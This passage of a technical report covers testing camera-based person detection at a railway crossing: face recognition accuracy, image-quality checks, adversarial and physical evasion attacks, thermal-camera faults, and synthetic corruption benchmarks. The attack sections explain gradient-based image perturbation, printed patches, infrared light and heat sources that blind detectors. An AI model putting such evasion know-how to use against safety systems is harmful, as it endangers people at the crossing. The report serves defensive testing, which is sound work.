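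The 2024 round added long-range video, in which warm and cold air bend the light and make the image waver. With a gallery of 48,000 and an FPIR of 1 percent, algorithms could recognise people at 300 m, even in strong turbulence, but accuracy fell significantly at 650 m and beyond. The subjects were cooperative and the camera had a long lens, so these results are an upper limit for passers-by. Accuracy at a given distance also depends on the optics. *GaitFace* (2026) tested four face recognition models on video frames taken at 100 m and described standard models as "practically ineffective" at that range.

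A separate long-range set includes footage from drones and pole-mounted cameras, and some of its subjects walk around. Liu and colleagues give NIST's results on it for four systems at an FPIR of 1 percent. Two commercial systems missed 66 and 53 percent of people, and two research systems, FarSight and one other, missed 32 and 54 percent. The galleries held only about 560 people on average, and the concourse gallery was over 80 times larger, so these rates are far worse than those on the concourse. FarSight's lead may come partly from gait and body shape, which the main FIVE test excludes.

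The 2024 miss rates in the table come from a slide deck, which gives only the best algorithm for each scene. On its web page *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024), NIST planned a public report by early 2025, and Hom and colleagues later gave a date of the second or third quarter of that year. As of May 2026, the page linked to no such report.

### Faults of the camera and faults of the subject

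When a face search fails, the operator needs to know whether the camera or the person caused the failure. The international standard ISO/IEC 29794-5 defines checks for this purpose, mainly for passport and visa photographs. NIST tests software that performs such checks in its Specific Image Defect Detection programme. NIST's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Quality* separates imaging-related properties, such as focus and illumination, from subject-related ones, such as head pose and facial expression. *FATE Quality Specific Image Defect Detection (SIDD)* (Yang, 2025) adds a third group for everything else. The table sorts the 20 measures in the programme's first report, *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 11* by Yang, Grother and colleagues (2023), into these groups.

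| Group | Measures |
|---|---|
| Subject | Head turned sideways, head raised or lowered, head tilted, eyes open, mouth open, eyeglasses, sunglasses, covered face |
| Camera | Resolution, motion blur, underexposure, overexposure, compression |
| Framing and scene | Number of faces, distance between the eyes in pixels, distance from the eyes to each of the four edges, uniformity of the background |

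Motion blur could belong to either of the first two groups, since it takes both a moving head and a long exposure.

The report covers eight algorithms from six developers. The algorithms measured head tilt best, with median errors of 1.2 to 2.0 degrees. Their errors for a head turned sideways were 2.9 to 10.0 degrees when NIST moved the camera around a still person, and 5.6 to 15.9 degrees when people turned their own heads. NIST cautiously estimates that a face has to be within about 15 degrees of facing the camera for recognition, so an algorithm that is typically wrong by 8 degrees cannot reliably identify which faces meet that limit.

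Results for the other measures varied more. On the eye measure, which divides the opening of the eye by the distance between the eyes, true values ran from 0 to about 0.2. Five of the seven algorithms that computed it had median errors of 0.02 or 0.03, and the other two had 0.17 and 0.85. When counting faces, the algorithms missed between 2.5 and 82.7 percent of them. The one that missed the fewest also reported 0.42 non-existent faces per image. A later version from the same developer missed 9.9 percent and reported no non-existent faces.

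NIST has since corrected some of its methods. In a draft supplement, Yang, Grother and colleagues (2024) added 10 degrees to the reference angles for one set of raised and lowered heads, after finding a systematic offset. The new error figures for that set replace those in the 2023 report. They also changed the score from the median error to the mean, with a penalty for images in which the software finds no face. Without the penalty, software that gives answers only for easy faces can look more accurate than software that attempts every face.

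The test sets are smallest for the faults most relevant to people who avoid cameras. NIST tested head tilt on 12,000 images, made by rotating police photographs, and motion blur on 6,000, but it tested sunglasses on only 40 images and covered faces on only 30. An algorithm that is wrong on 10 percent of covered faces would have about a 4 percent chance of getting all 30 right.

The programme also tests whether a single quality score predicts recognition failures. NIST sets the threshold so that 15 recognition algorithms fail, on average, to match 1 percent of pairs of photographs of the same person. It then discards the images with the lowest quality scores and recalculates the failure rate. If the scores were perfect, discarding the worst 1 percent would remove every failure. But some failures remain, and the scores are better at picking out the very worst images than the worst 5 percent.

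Yang has begun to measure how blur affects face recognition, dividing the standard deviation of the blur by the distance between the eyes so that large and small faces can be compared. Similarity scores for photographs of the same person fell as this ratio rose from 0 to 0.04. On a face with 20 pixels between the eyes, a ratio of 0.04 is a standard deviation of only 0.8 pixels.

These checks are designed for people who want a good photograph. In Yang's example, the software prompts a passport applicant to face forward, close their mouth and take off their glasses. A concourse camera system cannot do this with passers-by, so it can only use a low score to warn the operator that the face is unreadable. The railway could use a similar warning when something person-sized is moving near the track but the software cannot identify it.

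### Deliberate avoidance

The miss rates above exclude people who were trying to hide, because NIST left evasion out of both video evaluations. Grother and colleagues write that the likelihood of evasion may be reason enough not to use face recognition.

Some evidence comes from faces that the camera cannot see properly for reasons other than avoidance. In their own tests, Liu and colleagues found that FarSight's face recognition missed 57 percent of people at long range or from above when their faces were visible, and 83 percent when their faces were not. Adding gait and body shape lowered the 83 percent to 69 percent. The lower figure may roughly indicate how often such a system would miss people who cover their faces but walk normally. It does not apply to people who also stay out of view.

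NIST has studied face masks separately, in a 2020 report on algorithms from before the COVID-19 pandemic and a 2022 report on later ones. These tests are relevant to travellers who wear a mask for their health. Most of these travellers still look at the camera when asked, and they do not choose their mask to defeat the software. A good result with masks therefore shows that an algorithm can handle one kind of obstruction, but not that it can handle people who are trying to evade it.

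A 2023 NIST report measures how well passive software detects presentation attacks, in which someone shows the camera a disguise or a false face, such as a printed photograph of another person. The software is passive, meaning it works from ordinary images and the person does not have to do anything. This kind of detection protects a checkpoint where everyone must show a face, but it does not help with someone who looks at the floor, because the camera receives no false face.

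Because of this gap, a system may miss more people than its claimed accuracy suggests. Suppose a share e of the people on a watchlist try to avoid recognition and succeed with probability s, while the software misses a share m of the others. The overall miss rate is (1 − e)m + es. With the arena's best result, m is 3 percent. If one in ten people on the list avoids recognition every time, the overall rate is 12.7 percent. Halving m would lower it only to 11.4 percent. Nobody has measured e or s in these tests, and e is probably higher among wanted people than among the volunteers who walked through NIST's scenes.

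Using more cameras also helps less than the tests suggest. In the 2015 arena test, the best algorithm missed 31 percent of appearances across all cameras, but only 1 percent of people when it could use every appearance at every camera. More cameras help because someone who happens to look away from one will often face another, but this doesn't apply to someone who keeps their head down in front of all of them.

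The railway has the same problem with bodies instead of faces, and can measure it with two groups of volunteers on a closed track. One group crosses without knowing what the test is for, while the other knows where the camera is and tries to cross unseen. The railway should report the two miss rates separately, because a combined rate would depend on the relative sizes of the groups. It should also use a stricter rule than NIST, which gives credit for a match at any point in a clip, and count a person as found only if the software reports them in time to warn the train.

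## Perturbations made to cause errors

An attacker who fails can try something else, whereas fog and other natural degradations do not adapt to the software. A tester can sort natural degradations by cause, but it is more useful to sort attacks by what the attacker can change: the pixel values of a digital image, its whole appearance, the objects in the scene, or the signals that reach the sensor.

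### Goal, knowledge and capability

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can change. The NIST report *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025, AI 100-2 E2025) gives standard terms for all three.

An attack may target a system's availability, integrity or privacy. An availability attack stops the system from giving timely answers, for instance by overloading its computer. An integrity attack makes it give wrong answers, and a privacy attack extracts information about the model or its training data. At the crossing, hiding a person from the system and causing a false alarm are both integrity violations, although enough false alarms would also close the line.

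Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything, including the model's architecture and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows almost nothing and can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. Gray-box attacks lie in between. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical and explain that researchers study white-box attacks mainly to see how a system performs in the worst case.

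Keeping the model secret gives limited protection. Recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also build an attack on a substitute model and use it on the real one, which is called transfer, because different models tend to make similar mistakes. An attacker at the crossing who could query the model only by walking past the camera once a minute and watching for an alarm would need about 17 hours for 1,000 queries, so transfer is the more likely route. If the railway uses a public detector without further training, anyone can download the same model, and the attack is close to white-box.

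An attacker may control the training data, its labels, the model's parameters, the source code or the inputs to the finished model, and may also be able to query the model. An evasion attack changes only the inputs. Attackers who also control training data can plant a backdoor, which makes the model err whenever a chosen pattern appears. A test set without that pattern cannot reveal the backdoor, so the railway has to deal with this risk when it buys the software.

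### Small changes to a digital image

The most studied evasion attack keeps its pattern of pixel changes, δ, within a budget, ε. Under the most common limit, written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, no value may change by more than ε. Researchers usually scale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, so a budget of 8/255 allows a change of up to eight grey levels. Another limit, ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε, caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which lets the attacker change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. With an ε of 0.5 on a 32 by 32 colour image, which has 3,072 values, an attacker who spreads the changes evenly can move each value by about 2.3 levels.

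Trying every pattern is impossible even for such a small image, since a budget of eight levels gives 17 options for each of the 3,072 values. Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches step by step instead. It uses a loss L, a number that rises as the model gets closer to a wrong answer. The gradient ∇L shows how fast the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter. Each step is

x_{t+1} = Π(x_t + α · sign(∇L(x_t)))

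where x_t is the image after t steps and α is the step size. The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry in the gradient, so every pixel moves by α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then returns any pixel that has exceeded the budget to the nearest allowed value. The attack repeats this until the model errs or the steps run out.

Suppose an image has two pixels, one on a person with brightness x₁ = 60 and one on the background with brightness x₂ = 70. A toy detector reports a person if the two values differ by more than 3 levels. An attack can use the loss L = −(x₁ − x₂)², which rises as the pixels become more alike. Its gradient is −2(x₁ − x₂) = +20 for the first pixel and 2(x₁ − x₂) = −20 for the second, so the attack brightens the person and darkens the background. With a budget of 8 levels and a step size of 2, the attack makes the detector miss the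 person in two steps.

| Step | Person | Background | Difference | Detector's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 70 | 10 | Person |
| 1 | 62 | 68 | 6 | Person |
| 2 | 64 | 66 | 2 | Nobody |

With a budget of 3 levels, the second step would take both pixels one level past the limit. The projection would return them to 63 and 67, a difference of 4, and the detector would still find the person. No other change within the budget brings the pixels closer together, so for this image the detector is robust to changes of up to 3 levels.

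### Weak attacks and inflated scores

A test with a weak attack can make a fragile model look robust. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step the size of the whole budget. In the toy example, with a budget of 8, it moves the person's pixels to 68 and the background's to 62. The person is now 6 levels brighter than the background instead of 10 levels darker, and the detector still finds them. A tester who tried only this attack would report that the detector withstands changes of 8 levels, although PGD defeats it with changes of 4.

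Some defences hide the gradient without making the model safer. Suppose the toy detector first rounds each brightness to the nearest multiple of 10. A tiny change to a pixel now has no effect on the loss, so the gradient is zero and PGD never moves. But if an attacker raises the person's pixel by 6 levels, to 66, it rounds to 70, the same as the background, and the detector misses the person.

Attacks have repeatedly defeated published defences. Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks that got past ten methods for detecting adversarial images in one study and 13 defences in another. They advise developers to test a new defence with adaptive attacks, which are designed with that defence in mind.

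Adaptive attacks take expert work, so researchers also use AutoAttack, a fixed package of four attacks. APGD-CE and APGD-DLR are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses. FAB looks for the smallest change that causes an error. Square Attack alters randomly chosen squares and uses only the model's output scores, so hidden gradients do not stop it. A model is counted as correct on an image only if it withstands all four attacks. Scores also depend on how the package is run. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out FAB as too weak to matter and tested on a quarter of the images, and its scores were about half a point above the public ones.

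The public scores come from RobustBench, a leaderboard that fixes the images, the perturbation budget and the attack. It excludes models that use randomness or an optimisation loop to produce their answers, because such models can defeat gradient-based attacks without being robust. Its main ranking uses CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten categories. The ordinary model included for comparison correctly classifies 94.78 percent of clean images and none under attack. Four of the published defences score 1.35 percent or less under attack.

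AutoAttack can itself be too weak. One defence had 71.28 percent accuracy under AutoAttack, but 64.20 percent after RobustBench added attacks transferred from the model the defence was built on. Another fell from 18.50 to 7.40 percent when Square Attack had 30 tries instead of one. A third, MeanSparse, would rank first on CIFAR-10 with 75.28 percent, but an attack that approximates the hidden gradient lowers this to 73.10 percent and puts MeanSparse second.

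The table gives the leading scores in mid-2026. ImageNet contains ordinary photographs in 1,000 categories, and CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but with 100 categories.

| Data set | Budget | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 levels | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 levels | 75.22% | 42.67% |
| ImageNet | 4 levels | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The first two rows are RobustBench entries. The CIFAR-10 leader dates from 2024 and was still first in June 2026. The ImageNet row comes from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which ranks models by AutoAttack alone, so a stronger attack may lower that figure. Training on more data can raise scores considerably. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) used DataComp-1B, a very large collection of images, and beat the ImageNet record of the time by 11.4 points.

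Most of the leading models use adversarial training, in which developers generate attacks during training and teach the model to answer them correctly. This usually lowers accuracy on clean images. Bunzel compared 184 robust models with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture. On average, the robust models' accuracy on clean images was lower by 7.6 points in the CIFAR-10 ranking with a budget of 8 levels, 17.5 points on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 points on ImageNet. About half of the comparisons used a related architecture because no figure existed for the exact one. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 loss is 14.0 points.

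All of these models classify whole images, which is easier than finding a person 28 pixels high in a wide scene. Their scores therefore can't predict how a person detector would perform under attack, but the record of inflated results applies to detectors too. If a supplier claims its software is robust, the railway should ask which attack the supplier used, with what budget, and whether anyone designed an attack specifically for that product.

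### Changes too large for a pixel budget

A small pixel budget excludes many changes that people barely notice. Shifting the crossing image sideways by one pixel can change the pixels at the edge of a dark coat from 60 to 100, five times the usual budget. Brightening the whole picture by 20 levels exceeds the budget everywhere. Spatial and colour attacks therefore need their own limits, such as a maximum rotation in degrees or a maximum shift in hue.

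A patch attack can change the pixels in a small area of an image by any amount but leaves the rest unchanged, so the limit is on the size of the area. A 50 by 50 pixel patch covers about 5 percent of a 224 by 224 image.

An attacker can also make a new image from scratch. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a text-to-image model to attack sign recognition. This type of attack aims to produce a pattern that software classifies as a real traffic sign but people find unremarkable. A generated image has no original to compare it with, so a limit on pixel changes does not apply, and testers have to ask people what the image shows.

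People who want to get banned pictures past the automatic filters of online platforms have no pixel budget either, so they can alter a picture in obvious ways as long as viewers still understand it. *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations* (Stimberg, Chakrabarti and colleagues, NeurIPS 2023) presents a test that applies 22 alterations to ImageNet photographs, similar to ones Google had seen people use against its own filters. They fall into five groups: colour changes, geometric transformations, compositions with other pictures, overlays, and alterations made with machine learning. The researchers made each alteration as damaging as possible while allowing at most 2 of 50 sample images to become unrecognisable to them.

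Developers may train on 19 of the alterations, and the other three are reserved for testing. A model gets credit for a photograph only if it picks the correct one of 16 broad categories under all three test alterations. This rule is the right one for attacks because an attacker who can try several methods needs only one to work. The best model, the transformer ViT-B8, was right on 99.1 percent of unaltered images. It scored 87, 89 and 72 percent on the three test alterations separately, an average of 82 percent, but 61.9 percent under the all-three rule. The best models from the other four collections scored between 8.4 and 55.5 percent under the same rule.

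Different models had different weak points. Text written over the picture was the most damaging single alteration for CLIP, which matches images to text. It lowered CLIP's score from 88.0 to 65.7 percent, but ViT-B8's by only 3 points. These 2023 results are for models that have long been replaced, so they are a better guide to the type of problem than to its current size.

### Patterns and light in the scene

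An attacker at the crossing can rarely edit the image file but can easily put something in front of the camera. Vassilev and colleagues describe two early examples of such attacks: printed spectacle frames that made face recognition software miss the wearer or mistake them for someone else, and black and white stickers that made software misread a road sign. Detectors are harder to fool than software that only names the object in a picture, because a detector examines many overlapping regions at several sizes and the attack has to work in every relevant region.

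A physical pattern also has to work at every distance and angle from which the camera sees it. On the crossing camera, a pattern 30 cm wide covers 40 pixels at 10 m, 10 pixels at 40 m and 5 pixels at 80 m, which is too few to show fine detail. If the wearer turns 60 degrees away, the pattern appears half as wide, and folds in clothing distort it. Sunlight, floodlights and the camera's processing also change its colours. Researchers therefore optimise a pattern for its average effect over many simulated distances, angles and kinds of lighting, a method called expectation over transformation. A tester should report success separately for each distance, since success in a single photograph is weak evidence that the pattern works under other conditions.

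Attackers can use light instead of a printed pattern, either by projecting coloured shapes onto a sign, which people would notice, or by using infrared light, which they would not. *Invisible Reflections* (2024) caused sign recognition errors with reflected infrared laser light. The attack works only on cameras without an infrared filter. Most cameras have one to keep colours accurate, but some developers of self-driving cars leave it out to see better in the dark. The railway might also leave it out for night use, so it should check whether its camera has one.

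Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, report an infrared attack on traffic signs that succeeds more often than earlier ones in bright light and at various distances and angles, with equipment that costs under $50. They also propose a detection method with an F1 score of up to 99 percent. (The F1 score combines the share of attacks found with the share of alarms that are correct.)

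### Commercial systems

Most tests of physical attacks use research models. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, tested three published attacks on the sign recognition in four car models. The attacks had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of attack and system function. The overall success rate was 6.67 percent, compared with 51.6 percent in the original papers. That rate equals 2 out of 30, so the other two combinations must have worked every time.

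According to the study, attacks designed to hide a sign fail partly because the car's software keeps a detected sign in memory for a while, even if it detects nothing in later frames. Hiding a sign therefore requires fooling the software throughout the car's approach, while faking one requires fooling it only briefly.

A similar memory would affect the railway crossing. Someone who walks 8 m across the danger area at 1.4 m/s appears in about 143 frames. Suppose a pattern on their clothes hides them in 99 percent of frames, and the software raises an alarm after one detection. If the frames were independent, the person would stay hidden for the whole crossing only 24 percent of the time. A fake person shown for 143 frames and detected in 1 percent of them on average would cause an alarm 76 percent of the time. Successive frames look alike, so the real figures would be closer to the single-frame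 rates. Even so, a rule that makes hiding harder makes false alarms easier to cause. The railway should measure both kinds of attack over whole crossings, because success rates for single images can overstate or understate how often an attack succeeds.

The result for cars does not show that commercial systems are safe. The attacks were designed for other models, so the test measured how well they transferred to the cars. Someone who bought one of the cars and experimented on it might find more effective attacks, and two of the tested attacks worked even without such experiments.

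### Interference with the sensor

An attacker can also target the camera itself. Liao and colleagues studied electromagnetic signals that distort the picture before any software processes it. *PaniCar* found that flashing lights can disrupt a detector's confidence. In earlier studies, wearing hot or cold materials hid people from fixed thermal security cameras, which form images from heat.

Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *The Heat is On*, looked for faults in how thermal cameras process images. They tested three cameras sold for vehicles and drones, three detectors (YOLOv5, YOLOv8 and Faster R-CNN) and two fusion models, which combine thermal and colour images. They assumed an attacker who knows the camera's published specifications and can place a heat source near the road, but has no access to the vehicle or its software.

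The first fault is a loss of contrast. A thermal sensor records thousands of levels, which the camera compresses into 256. In the simplest method, the coldest point becomes 0 and the hottest 255. If a scene spans 400 sensor units, a person 300 units above the coldest point has a brightness of 191. If a much hotter object stretches the range to 2,000 units, the person's brightness drops to 38, nearly the same as the background. Better cameras use more elaborate methods, but in many scenes these behave like the simplest one. At one typical setting, this happened in 19, 35 and 61 percent of the images in three public data sets.

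The second fault comes from calibration. The camera regularly corrects for drift in its sensor, and a strong heat source in view during a correction can leave a false shape in the picture for minutes after the source has gone. The third comes from reflections in the lens, which can create a false image elsewhere in the frame.

The researchers then drove the cameras past a heat source at 40 km/h. The first results column gives the share of frames in which the detectors missed a real person standing beside the source. The second gives how often they detected the false shape from the calibration fault as a person. Ranges show the spread across the three detectors.

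| Camera | Real person missed | False person reported |
|---|---|---|
| InfiRay T2S | 93–100% | At least 91.8% |
| FLIR Boson | 100% | At least 55.1% |
| FPV XK-C130 | 43–78% | At least 83.6% |

In a comparable night test without the heat source, the detectors found a pedestrian at least 96 percent of the time. The Boson result needs some caution because the researchers set the camera to use the simple contrast method in that night test, which shows how bad the fault is when it occurs but not how often. The T2S results were nearly as poor.

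A second type of sensor did not reliably solve the problem. Without the attack, both fusion models scored at least 0.94 for pedestrians on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers added the contrast fault to the thermal images of a public data set, but not to the colour images, one model's score fell by 0.31 and the other's by 0.80. Changes to the processing helped much more, cutting the loss of accuracy for pedestrians on that data set from 50 to 4 percent and removing the false shapes in all the outdoor tests.

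Heat sources naturally present in a scene can trigger the same faults without an attacker, according to the University of Florida's (2026) summary of the study. If the railway added a thermal camera at the crossing, a hot locomotive could hide a person standing nearby. The calibration fault is probably less of a concern there, because fixed cameras commonly recalibrate with a shutter, and the study tested a method that does not use one.

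### Are small perturbations a realistic threat?

Stimberg and colleagues write that most real attacks on machine learning don't resemble the attacks with small perturbation budgets that researchers study, and the recorded cases support this. In the second half of 2020, ID.me, a company that checks identities for US state agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks. According to Vassilev and colleagues, people used masks, deepfakes and pictures of others. In a later case, prosecutors said that a man had used wigs to get fake driving licences past the same service. Researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages had marked as uncertain, and found 100 adversarial ones. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation.

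The web-page evidence is weaker than it looks because software sent only uncertain cases to human analysts. A well-optimised attack makes a model confidently wrong, so it would not have been among the 4,600. Small perturbations are also designed to be hard to notice, so recorded cases probably understate their use. Researchers have evaded commercial malware and email filters, in one case by training a substitute model, but these were demonstrations and did not involve images.

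Supporters also defend small-budget tests for reasons other than security. RobustBench lists uses in transfer learning, in making models easier to interpret, and in robustness to kinds of change not seen in training. But Stimberg and colleagues found that training against small perturbations did not help with their obfuscations. Training on the obfuscations did help, and it also improved accuracy on all eight ImageNet variants they tried.

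Whether the threat is realistic depends mostly on who supplies the image. Someone who uploads a file to a website controls every pixel and can try again after each failure, so a small-budget attack is practical there. At the crossing, an attacker would need access to the video between the camera and the computer, and a person with that access could replay a recording of an empty track instead. The railway would gain little from adversarial training, which could also reduce the detector's accuracy on ordinary days. A small-budget test on stored images is still worth running because it takes little effort and can reveal that the detector depends on fragile details, but the result does not estimate the risk from attackers.

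### A threat model for the crossing

The plausible attackers at the crossing are trespassers, such as cable thieves, who want to cross without setting off an alarm, and vandals, who want to stop trains.

| | Trespasser | Vandal |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The software misses a real person | The software reports a person who is not there, or cannot see at all |
| Knowledge | Position of the camera; possibly the type of detector | The same |
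| Can change | Clothing, posture, objects carried | Objects and pictures near the track, light aimed at the camera, the camera's window |
| Cannot change | Software, stored images, the video link | The same |
| Succeeds if | No report comes in time to stop the train | An alarm lasts long enough to stop a train, or the camera is blind and nobody notices |

A train travelling at 100 km/h that brakes at 0.7 m/s² takes about 550 m to stop. A report is therefore in time only if it comes at least 20 seconds, plus the time needed to alert the driver, before the train would reach the crossing at full speed.

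The last two rows determine what the test covers. The threat model excludes people who can open the cabinet or alter the software, because locks, encryption and supplier checks protect against them better than image tests do. The railway should record this exclusion so that nobody later takes a good test result as proof that the system is safe from insiders. Finding attacks that nobody has thought of requires a different kind of search.

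Since the detector's type may become known, the tester should assume that the attacker has a copy of it. Attacks built on that copy give an upper limit on the harm from printed patterns. The tester should also try methods that need no expertise, such as a hood, a crouch or an umbrella, because the recorded cases suggest that real attackers start with these. Every test of a printed pattern needs a control in which the same person carries a plain board of the same size, because a large board hides enough of the body to cause misses whatever is printed on it.

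The threat model has to change with the equipment. If the infrared filter is removed to improve night vision, a vandal could also cause errors with infrared light, which people can't see. With a thermal camera, a vandal could also use heat.

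## Producing test images and combining conditions

Test images for each condition on the tester's list can come from four sources. A formula can add the degradation to a clean image, software can render an artificial scene, a generative model (a network trained to produce pictures) can repaint a photograph, or someone can take photographs in the real condition.

| Source | Cost | Control | Realism | What can go wrong with the labels |
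|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas | Very low | Exact | Depends on the formula and on knowing distances | The effect may move or erase the person |
| Rendered scenes | High to build, then low | Exact, including viewpoint and obstacles | People and surfaces can look artificial | Labels include people nobody could see |
| Generative models | Low | Loose, without physical units | Convincing overall, unreliable in detail | The model may remove, move or add a person |
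| Real photographs | High | Almost none over the weather | Complete | Annotators overlook the people who are hardest to see |

### Formulas applied to clean images

The formula method became standard with ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019. It has 15 corruptions in four groups: noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom), weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and digital (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each corruption has five severity levels, and applying the resulting 75 variants to ImageNet's 50,000 validation images produces 3.75 million test images. Where possible, the program also varies the effect within a level, for instance by drawing a different fog cloud for each image.

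Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on these corruptions, because those who did would overestimate their model's robustness. For tuning a model, they supply four others: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, altered colour saturation and spatter, which imitates rain or mud on the lens. They saved all the images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so a test of Gaussian noise also slightly tests the effect of compression.

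ImageNet-C leaves out many of the conditions on the crossing's list. None of its 15 corruptions puts an obstacle in front of the target, changes the camera's position or imitates a dark night, and mud appears only in the extra set. It does not deliberately combine corruptions. Every image contains an object to name, so the benchmark cannot measure false alarms in an empty scene. Testing a detector also requires labels that mark where a person is, and elastic distortion can shift the person out of the labelled box.

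The formulas also ignore distance. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) still makes this simplification, simulating fog by blending each image with a random cloud pattern at 40 to 80 percent opacity. At 60 percent, a person 10 m away and a person 80 m away both keep 40 percent of their contrast. In real fog with a visibility of 100 m, the nearer person would keep about 74 percent and the farther one about 9 percent. The same paper simulates motion blur by smearing the whole image sideways by 15 to 34 pixels, which looks more like the blur from a swinging camera than the blur of a cyclist passing a fixed one.

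Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, built 20 corruptions, most of which use each pixel's distance from the camera. Their fog applies the standard fog equation pixel by pixel. For defocus, the software splits the picture into layers by distance, blurs each layer according to how far it lies from the one in focus, and recombines them. For camera shake, it turns the picture into a 3D point cloud, moves a virtual camera through it, fills the gaps that open behind objects, and combines the views, so nearby objects smear more than distant ones. A few corruptions need a complete 3D model of the scene, including one that changes the viewpoint until another object blocks the target.

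Using distances to blur an image adds little computing time. Depth-based defocus took 0.87 seconds for 128 small images, against 0.54 seconds for ordinary defocus. Most photographs come without distances, so Kar and colleagues also tried a network that estimates them. A test model's errors on images made with estimated distances had a correlation of 0.79 with its errors on images made with true distances, where 1 would mean that the errors rise and fall exactly together. The railway's camera never moves, so a surveyor can measure the distance to each part of the ground once, which is better than estimating it. The position of a person's feet then gives that person's distance.

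*SLAM Adversarial Lab* (Hefny, Dantu and Ko, 2026) presents a program for testing SLAM software, which works out a camera's path from its video while mapping the surroundings. The tester sets effects in physical units, with fog as a visibility in metres, rain in millimetres per hour, and motion blur as a camera speed and an exposure time. The program draws rain as both haze and streaks, and keeps spots of dirt in the same place from frame to frame. It can also chain effects, so that one sequence contains both rain and dirt.

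Parameters in physical units still need a definition. Hefny and colleagues calculate fog density as 3.912 divided by the visibility, so 2 percent of contrast survives at that distance. In "100 m" fog, a person 80 m away then keeps 4 percent of the contrast, compared with 9 percent if visibility is defined by 5 percent contrast. A test report should therefore state which definition the tester used.

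### Rendered scenes, generated images and photographs

A renderer can show the same scene with and without fog. *FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic driving data set, pairs each foggy frame with a clear one and grades the fog as light, moderate or dense. A detector trained on clear frames found 56 percent of objects in light fog and 25 percent in dense fog. Training on foggy frames raised these figures to 64 and 59 percent. Kar and colleagues warn that results from simulators may not carry over to real scenes. The detector trained on foggy frames was also tested on the same kind of artificial fog, which may have inflated its scores.

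Labels from a renderer can be too strict because they include every person in the scene. At a visibility of 60 m, a coat that normally differs from its background by 40 grey levels differs by less than one level at 80 m. The image then holds almost no trace of the person, but failing to detect them still counts as a miss. Images degraded by formula have the same problem. The tester should move such people to the negative test cases.

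Hefny and colleagues use a generative model to turn day into night. The model processes each frame separately, so the video may flicker, but it largely preserves the layout of the scene. That may be enough for testing software that follows fixed landmarks. It is a weaker assurance for testing a detector, because a model could blend a figure 28 pixels high into the ballast while leaving the rails and the cabinet in place, and the image would still be labelled as containing a person. Someone therefore has to check every image against its label. The tester also cannot set such a model to produce a specific light level, such as 10 lux on the track.

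Real photographs are realistic, but the tester cannot control the weather in them. Hefny and colleagues point out that a recorded fog sequence may not have the wanted visibility, and may also be darker because night was falling. *AegisBench* (2026), a test of person detection for aerial search and rescue, uses synthetic effects because disaster footage almost never comes with a clear view of the same scene.

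Labels on real photographs are least reliable in the conditions where testing matters most, because annotators miss people too. Suppose 100 people stand in fog, annotators can see 80 of them, and the detector finds 60 of those 80 and none of the others. The measured miss rate is 25 percent, but the true rate is 40 percent. At the crossing, volunteers can stand on marked spots at recorded times, so that the labels do not depend on anyone seeing them in the picture. If they repeat the positions on a clear day, the fixed camera records matched foggy and clear images, which disaster footage lacks.

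### Whether synthetic results predict real ones

In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested this on models that label every pixel of a street scene. They trained all the models on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs, then scored them on Cityscapes images with ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions at the middle severity level and on ACDC, a set of real photographs of similar streets at night and in fog, rain and snow. The table shows how closely the synthetic scores followed the real ones.

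| Synthetic test | Real test | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 corruptions | All of ACDC | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for comparing models, though not for every condition. The averages support this, but the results for individual conditions are harder to interpret, because synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did. Part of the correlation probably arises because better models do better whatever the corruption looks like. The study used ImageNet-C's fog, which ignores distance, so it does not show whether distance-based fog would predict better.

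A high correlation also does not show how large the loss is. If every model lost twice as much accuracy in real snow as in synthetic snow, the correlation could still be 1. Synthetic tests can probably overestimate or underestimate the loss, since Feng and Zhou's simulated darkness did more harm than real darkness, while Kassaw and colleagues' pasted boxes did less harm than real obstacles.

Matching the appearance of real images only partly validates synthetic ones. *CrowdCC* adjusted its rain and snow until selected measures of appearance fell between the 10th and 90th percentiles of those in real weather photographs. The paper notes that this checks only appearance, not whether models would rank the same way in real weather. The railway can use synthetic images to choose between detectors and find troublesome conditions, but it needs real ones to estimate a miss rate. The volunteers' matched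 pairs would also test the formulas. If the detector misses 20 percent of people in the simulated fog and 35 percent in real fog of the same visibility, the formula is too mild for this camera.

### When conditions occur together

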